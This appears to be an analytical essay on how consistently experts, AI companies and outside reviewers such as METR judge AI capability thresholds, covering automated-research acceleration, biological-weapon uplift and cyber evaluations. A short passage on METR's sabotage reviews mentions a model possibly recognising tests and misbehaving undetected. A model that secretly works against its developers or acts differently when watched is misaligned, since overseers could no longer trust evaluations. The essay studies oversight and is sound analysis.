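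### What outside experts think about thresholds

Outside experts don't depend on one company for their jobs, but surveys of them have mostly covered rules and risks in general. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. Researchers from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD invited 379 people in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale.

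The experts largely agreed on general principles. They thought several groups should set thresholds together, not companies or governments alone, and that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Most thought a company should disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold. They recognised that conflicts of interest could lead companies to underestimate risks, intentionally or not.

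The experts agreed much less on how to put the principles into practice. Almost everyone wanted thresholds to be justified, but they reached no consensus on what should justify a particular one. They were divided on how many levels to have and how to use limits on training compute, though they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They did not agree on what a company should do beyond disclosure after a model exceeds a threshold. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all.

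The experts were asked what the rules should be, not whether a particular model had crossed a particular threshold, so their disagreements are not noise. The survey helps explain why companies' frameworks are so different, since a company looking for an expert consensus on where to draw the line would not have found one.

The term "capability threshold" has more than one meaning. Schuett and colleagues defined it for their participants as a threshold based on both a model's capabilities and adequate safeguards, and warned that others use it for capabilities alone. A model that could help someone build a weapon but has excellent safeguards may not have crossed the threshold under their definition, though it has if only capabilities count. Two experts who understood the model equally well could give opposite answers without knowing that they were using different definitions.

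The survey has other limits. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and about 160 people answered the first question and about 113 the last. People with a strong interest in thresholds may have been more likely to keep answering. Schuett and colleagues also note that a survey about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable, a milder version of the leading wording in Anthropic's survey. The answers date from 2024 and predate the models that made these questions urgent.

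### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts come closer to a threshold determination because every expert estimates the same quantity. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed strong safeguards on both the models and the sale of synthetic DNA.

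A company can't tell from a median how much its choice of expert would matter. A median of 1.5% could come from a group whose answers all fell between 1% and 2%, or from one whose answers ran from 0.01% to 20%. Ratios are also more informative than differences when probabilities are this small, because estimates of 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart even though one is ten times the other.

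Most experts in the study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model had already done so in 2025. If the experts had agreed closely on a date in the 2030s, their agreement would have looked like expertise, and a noise audit would have found little wrong with their forecasts despite the shared error.

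## When an outside reviewer examined the same evidence

Few experts who answer surveys about AI risk have seen a developer's own data, but METR, the nonprofit that had criticised Anthropic's staff survey, saw a great deal of Anthropic's in the autumn of 2026. In August Anthropic had said that AI was not yet doubling the pace of the company's progress, which would have crossed a capability threshold. METR's later review of the same question, for the same date and with much of the same evidence, is the closest anyone has publicly come to repeating a threshold determination.

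### What counts as doubling

The threshold concerns AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 gives two ways to reach it. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

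- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The new rate has to be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to the research.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or more computing power.
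- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have produced in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so a doubled pace would achieve that in one year. A threshold of 18, twice nine, would be much too low, because an 18-fold gain in a year is only about 1.3 times the earlier pace.

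An earlier version of the rule was open to a more serious misreading. It referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers told Anthropic could mean either that capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April the company specified that it meant capabilities.

Researchers have to become far more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress, because computing power doesn't speed up with them. In Anthropic's example, computing power still grows only threefold in a year, so algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would generally have to improve two to three times as fast. If this progress depends equally on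 researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, as Cotra assumes, it grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour.

Anthropic's argument about Claude Mythos Preview in April implied a much less generous conversion, in which staff would need to be about 40 times as productive as without AI to double the pace of progress. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. That is enough to double the pace of progress by Cotra's conversion, but less than a third of what is needed by Anthropic's. Two assessors could therefore accept the same poll result and disagree about whether it meets the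 threshold.

### Five verdicts in three months

Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company wrote in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also admitted it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold, SiliconANGLE reported.

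Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2 and that it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic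 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's progress up to October. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted text. After reading the public version, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then published two verdicts of its own. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned public share offering, it said that the company had met the threshold. It based the second verdict on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

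| Published | Assessor | What the verdict covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, risk report | Progress up to 15 July | Not crossed |
| 5 November | METR, review of that report | Progress up to 15 July | Plausibly crossed, but most researchers leaned against |
| 6 November | Cotra | Progress up to October | Crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, system card | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed, but uncertain |
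| 10 November | Anthropic, filing | Future models and overall progress | Crossed |

The verdict in this table seems to change almost every time someone gives one, but most of the changes have explanations other than noisy judgement.

### Dates

Cotra's verdict concerns a later date than the August report, and in between Anthropic's models improved and more results became available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. The system card for a Haiku model gave an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to about 1.9 when recent unreleased models were added. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

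An estimate made in July was also bound to be less precise than one made in October. The faster trend began around October 2025, so assessors had about nine months of data on it in mid-July and about twelve in October. If new models arrive at a steady rate and their scores are equally accurate, the slope of a nine-month trend is about one and a half times as uncertain as that of a twelve-month trend. A careful person could therefore have said "probably not" in July and "probably" in October without being inconsistent.

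Anthropic itself doubts that it can notice acceleration promptly. Zinner compared three versions of the share-sale filing and found that on 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company explained that much of its data comes from lagging indicators, because the research behind a new model is long finished by the time the model scores well on benchmarks. Relying on such data generally makes verdicts late, a bias that any assessor using the same data would share.

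### Readings of the rule

Zinner points out that the system card and the filing do not contradict each other, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The rule allows for both. A doubled pace is a property of a series of models, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for a single model to meet that condition.

The word "expect" is even more open to interpretation, because the policy doesn't say how soon the doubling has to come. One assessor might count only what the next model is likely to bring, while another might count anything likely within two years. The word was already in the policy in July, so in August someone who thought a doubling was coming could have declared the threshold met. Anthropic has not said which future models its November verdict refers to, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

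The type of document may matter too. A company selling shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose risks generously, since investors can sue over what it left out. A system card accompanies a product the company wants to release, which gives it an incentive to disclose less. Anthropic's staff may still have applied the same standard in both.

The baseline is also ambiguous, though less obviously. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires comparing it with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly. Suppose a company's score on an index rose by 10 points in one year and 15 in the next, and has since risen by 24 points a year. The current pace is 1.9 times the average of the two earlier years, but only 1.6 times the faster one. If that faster year included at least three generations of models, the company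 has not doubled its pace under the policy.

There is some evidence that the real trend had such a bend. Epoch AI, which designed the index that Anthropic adapted, studied four measures of progress across the industry. On three of them, including its index, progress had sped up, and two separate straight lines fitted the data from 2023 onward best. Epoch AI thinks the change came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first of these appeared in autumn 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period. Anthropic's own progress may not have followed the industry's, though. METR thought the company had been relatively slow before late 2025, which would also make the later acceleration look larger.

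The policy's phrase about the absence of AI contributions can also be read in two ways. The rate that Anthropic "would expect" could simply be a continuation of the old trend or, more strictly, the rate at which the company would be progressing now without help from AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace is twice the old one, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace, so the overall pace is only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace expected without AI.

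A good argument against the stricter reading is that it makes the second condition almost redundant, because if the pace is double what it would have been without AI, AI must have contributed a lot. Still, a careful assessor could defend either reading, and the choice between them matters more than any plausible dispute over whether the measured acceleration is 1.9 or 2.1.

### Access and calculations

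Cotra and METR's team had very different information. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, data on computing power, and forecasts for a future model. They did not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

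Readers of the public report saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. This is understandable, because a description of how it had improved its models faster could be very useful to a rival. But the redactions mean that Cotra and METR's team cannot be treated as two assessors of the same evidence.

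METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it.

The public part of the assessment relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on how it is calculated.

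| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than it should be for a threshold decision. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the trend. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so an analyst couldn't choose between them by fit alone.

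METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. The first is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. In that case, the acceleration was probably smaller than 1.9, and Anthropic's claim in August looks more likely to be correct. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. If so, other companies' scores are inflated and 1.4 is the misleading figure.

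This resembles the automated graders that gave stable results when rerun but different results when researchers changed the grader. Rerunning METR's main analysis would always give 1.9, but a second competent team with the same data might have chosen another assumption about difficulty and published 1.3 or 2.6. If a company's verdict depends on which team did the analysis, that is noise, even though no assessor was careless or changed their mind.

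Assessors also had to decide how much of the acceleration was due to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on the question and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be "plausible", so this disagreement probably affected the verdicts less than the disagreement about the pace itself.

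### What is left

The remaining disagreement is between Anthropic in August and METR in November about the mid-July models. Both applied the same written rule to the same date, and METR had the private report and other internal data. They also nearly agreed on the acceleration. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, and both thought the true value could plausibly be above 2.

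They disagreed about how to describe this to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's opinion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The statement "less than a factor of 2" was literally true of an estimate of 1.97, but it didn't tell readers how close to 2 the estimate was. I expect most of them imagined something like 1.5.

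A yes-or-no rule works badly when the estimate is this close to the threshold. If the errors in METR's main estimate roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies about a 40% chance that the true acceleration was above 2. An assessor who asks whether a doubling is more likely than not would conclude that the company has not crossed the threshold, while one who asks whether a doubling can be ruled out would conclude that it has. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", suggests the first standard but doesn't specify a probability.

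Because the estimate was so close to the threshold, a split among the researchers would also be weak evidence of how noisy their judgments were. The spread of their individual estimates would be more useful, but neither organisation has published it. "Most" researchers leaned against concluding that the threshold had been crossed, but "most" could mean 60%, in which case 48% of pairs of researchers would disagree, or 90%, in which case only 18% would.

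Opinions within METR seem to have varied quite widely. Its team was not unanimous that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October. Four months earlier, Kwa (2026) published a note on METR's research site about Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The note opens with a warning that others at METR disagreed with its assumptions and conclusion. It concerned productivity, not the pace of progress, so it isn't a verdict on the threshold. But it shows that METR's published opinion on such questions may depend on who on its staff writes it.

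### METR's other reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against the company or its users. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the first of these reports. It summarises Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk, and that this would hold for future models within certain limits.

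In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. A machine-written summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur lists two main disagreements: Opus 4.6 might have recognised that Anthropic was testing its behaviour, which would weaken the results, and it might have misbehaved in ways nobody had detected.

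The table sets these beside METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research.

| Review | Subject | View of the conclusion | Main criticism | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Some of the supporting arguments | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other material |
| March 2026 | Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was low | Tests that the model might recognise, undetected misbehaviour | Unredacted report, other non-public evidence |
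| May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low, largely on other evidence | The report did not adequately support its conclusion | Some internal evidence, much of it in summary |
| November 2026 | Automated research, models of mid-July | Agreed that the risk was low | The public text understated the acceleration | Private report, internal data, interviews |

METR agreed with all four of Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk but found fault with the reasoning each time. The agreement is weak evidence that such judgments are consistent, because all four conclusions were that the risk was low or very low, and assessors usually agree about cases far from the threshold even when their judgments are noisy. The answer was close on only one question, whether progress had doubled by mid-July, and that was where METR's wording differed most from Anthropic's.

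Words such as "very low" can also hide disagreement. One assessor may use them for a chance of one in 1,000 and another for one in 100,000. Both would sign the same sentence although their estimates differ a hundredfold, and an audit that recorded only the words would find no noise.

METR's criticisms may be better evidence than its conclusions. The nonprofit's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that the public could not see. METR's other objection in May, that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely, had become the main subject of dispute six months later. A simple comparison of METR's and Anthropic's verdicts would have missed this gap in the company's reasoning.

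### Why the agreement may be overstated

In a noise audit, the organisers would choose assessors without regard to their likely answers. Anthropic invited METR, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had singled out in September as a suitable evaluator for leading AI companies. Companies have good reasons to choose METR, since few other groups have the necessary skills. But a company is unlikely to invite reviewers it expects to be hostile or incompetent, so those it chooses probably agree with it more often than a random sample of qualified people would.

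METR does not accept payment for its reviews, but it depends on companies for access to their models and data, and AI companies give it free use of their models for its research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These precautions are reasonable, but they can't remove the general incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

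The company also influences which questions a reviewer answers. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so it is impossible to know whether METR and Anthropic would have agreed.

A right of veto can distort the record even if every review is honest. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, seven supportive and three critical, and blocks two of the critical ones. Readers will see seven supportive reviews out of eight, or 88% instead of 70%. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review in May but did not. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose that redactions had affected its findings. This is a considerable improvement because readers at least know that something is missing, but METR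 said they still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Reviewers also usually read the company's conclusion first, which may anchor their estimates and gives them a ready-made way to divide up the problem. With the sabotage reports, the reviewer also influenced the company. METR received drafts, asked questions and commented, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version of the Opus 4.6 report to resemble the draft of 3 March. Revising a report after criticism is likely to improve it, but the reviewer's agreement with the final version then partly reflects the reviewer's own contribution. A noise audit would therefore need both sides' opinions from before they spoke to each other.

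The most serious difficulty is that both sides may make the same mistake because they rely on the same data and assumptions. Suppose two assessors each give the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and about 6% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. Now suppose that half of each assessor's mistakes come from misleading shared data and the rest are independent. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, but they agree 82% of the time, and about 14% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong.

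METR calculated its figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's indicators, and its main estimate of 1.9 uses Anthropic's index and scores. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly close to the maximum. If the index measures progress badly, both organisations will be wrong in the same direction. METR tried several alternative analyses, which reduces the risk of a shared statistical mistake, but it could do less about the choice of benchmark tasks. These tasks can be graded automatically and may not represent the messier parts of research.

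Some evidence also suggests that METR did not simply adopt Anthropic's view. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it seems to have changed its mind because of the data. METR also criticised the public report in the weeks when Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares, when criticism could be especially damaging to the company. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is more interesting than most because he helps make the company's formal decisions, but he wrote his response after METR had published.

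Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk show how little agreement between a developer and an outside reviewer can reveal about accuracy. In February Anthropic rated the risk as very low, and in March METR broadly accepted the company's case for Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The August rating covers newer models, so both ratings may have been right when Anthropic gave them. If the earlier rating was too low, METR and Anthropic made the same mistake, and comparing their verdicts could not have revealed it.

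## How different companies classified comparable models

METR and Anthropic applied the same rule to the same models. When two companies classify similar models, they apply different rules to different systems and usually plan different safeguards, so a difference between their verdicts is weaker evidence of noise. The comparison is still useful, because if the rules and facts can't explain a difference, judgement is one of the few explanations left.

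### Three biological verdicts in 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that they thought might help a beginner make a biological weapon, though none could say for certain that its model would.

Anthropic moved first, applying its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote its reasoning that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the worry as a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh making a far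 more destructive weapon.

Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group used only basic internet resources, while another also used Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises the model's system card, gives average scores of 25% without the model and 63% with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic considered too close to its limit of 2.8 to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model with a ratio of 1.70.

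These ratios are very imprecise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be from about 1.4 to 4.4. With a similar margin, Sonnet 4's could be from 0.9 to 3.1. Both ranges include the limit, so a second trial with new participants could easily have put either model on the other side of it. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was weaker, but the trial alone could not have distinguished the two models.

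OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT Agent* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold for biology, but chose to treat it as High. On 1 August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that its model had reached the alert level below the biological threshold. The company left the final classification to further study and released the model with extra safeguards.

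| Model | Finding | Evidence cited | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule the threshold out | Planning trial, rising test scores | Filters on biological requests, tighter security against theft |
| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Small gains over models already near the threshold, expert ratings | The safeguards that High requires |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert level reached, threshold undecided | Higher test scores, more detailed answers, expert red-teaming | Extra filters, monitoring and account bans |

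All three companies treated uncertain cases in much the same way, but under different labels. Anthropic's rule also covered models that were too close to the threshold, and Google DeepMind had an alert level for doubtful cases. OpenAI had no separate level for such cases, so it used its High label as a precaution.

The agreement isn't very strong evidence of consistent judgement, because the three verdicts were not independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already knew what Anthropic had decided, and both used tests from SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum had also described an emerging consensus on treating help for non-experts as the main biological threshold.

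A similar classification also does not guarantee similar protection. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people with this access generated about 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic later searched the exchanges, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Its own teams produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming.

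### Why ChatGPT agent and not o3?

More puzzlingly, OpenAI classified two of its own models differently. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a July 2025 commentary, points out that ChatGPT agent performed much like the earlier o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI had described its models in the spring as "on the cusp" of High but had not classified o3 as High.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. It did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments. On ten very difficult biology questions that required extensive literature searches, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with the agent and reported an average success rate of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They also found mistakes that could set a fairly experienced person back by months, so an assessor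 could cite the experts for either verdict.

Some of the evidence also depended on when the testers collected it. While SecureBio was testing the agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long searches. It then scored below o3 on parts of two tests. An assessor who saw only those results might have concluded that the new model was less capable.

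OpenAI explained that recent improvements might each seem minor but could together push a model over the threshold. This is sensible, since a company that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a large enough change to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent rather than one model earlier or later. *GPT-5* uses almost the same precautionary wording for OpenAI's next major model.

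### A trial with 153 beginners

Shortly after Anthropic's decision, researchers began testing whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet.

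The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Only nine people completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

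Neither measured difference was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, though, the advantage of AI on the cell task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. Overall, people with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But many models misidentified the DNA sequences and materials that participants needed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

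The result does not rule out a substantial effect, though it seems to contradict the companies' caution. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 13% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate.

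Two companies could therefore read the trial correctly and still make different decisions. A company that acts only if a doubling is more likely than not could clear the model, while one that has to rule out a doubling would add safeguards.

The trial and the companies' tests also measured different things. Anthropic's participants wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, while Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image. A determined attacker might use a model much more effectively. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case or of what later models and tools could do.

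Still, the trial should make companies less confident that a model that scores high on biology questions would substantially help someone in a laboratory. Companies cited such scores heavily in 2025, and forecasters also expected far more success in the trial than occurred.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not have this result when they made their decisions. Even with it, a precaution could have been reasonable as long as the burden of the safeguards was much smaller than the harm they might prevent. The trial would better support relaxing those safeguards if it had been large enough to rule out a doubling and had used the models that companies sell today.

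### From beginners to specialists

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would treat Claude Mythos 5 as able to help beginners with known weapons. Later that year, it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have this ability, which sounds more like a finding than a precaution.

The verdict on the higher threshold, for novel weapons, was more difficult. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and released Fable 5.1, the public version, with biological safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that the earlier Fable 5's safeguards handed conversations to an older model over a "sometimes comically" wide range of biology questions.

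Anthropic's classification of Mythos 5 depended heavily on which version of its rule applied. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the 2025 wording, a model crossed the higher threshold if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons, and an assessor could plausibly have found that Mythos 5 met that description. Under the current rule, a model has to be able to stand in for a rare specialist, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 couldn't.

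OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Critical threshold for biology, which a model meets if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model might do this without matching the world's leading specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore classify the same model differently even if they agreed about its abilities.

Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's more recent decision. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, from the public evidence, that the model probably hadn't crossed the higher threshold. But it objects that Anthropic relied on subjective assessments from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In a group that small, replacing one or two people could change the overall impression. Anthropic also hadn't disclosed any outside assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders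 a similar version of the model to review for other risks.

### Two cyber models on the same tests

Cybersecurity offers a better comparison, because Britain's AI Security Institute gave two similar models the same tasks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The most realistic tests were simulated attacks on computer networks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. The later version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems.

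| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the institute's six longest single-skill tasks. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the testers removed a limit on how much text it could process.

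Willison (2026) summarised the institute's findings at the end of April by calling GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, except that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release.

Ten attempts are too few to establish which model was better at The Last Ones. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 attempts between them, their scores would differ by at least three in more than a third of cases. Equal scores are also weak evidence of equal ability, because a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence that the later Mythos Preview was more capable, but Anthropic announced the restricted release before the institute published that result.

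The companies' formal rules explain part of the difference in access. OpenAI wrote in August that it had rated its earlier models High rather than Critical for cybersecurity, and its framework allows the release of High models with adequate safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no threshold required the company to hold Mythos Preview back because of that risk.

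The test results could support either decision. Restricting a model gives selected defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get the same tool, while general release makes the model available to many more defenders. Which is safer depends on how quickly defenders can act and how soon attackers will have something similar. The institute's simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the scores couldn't establish how dangerous either model would be against a well-protected company.

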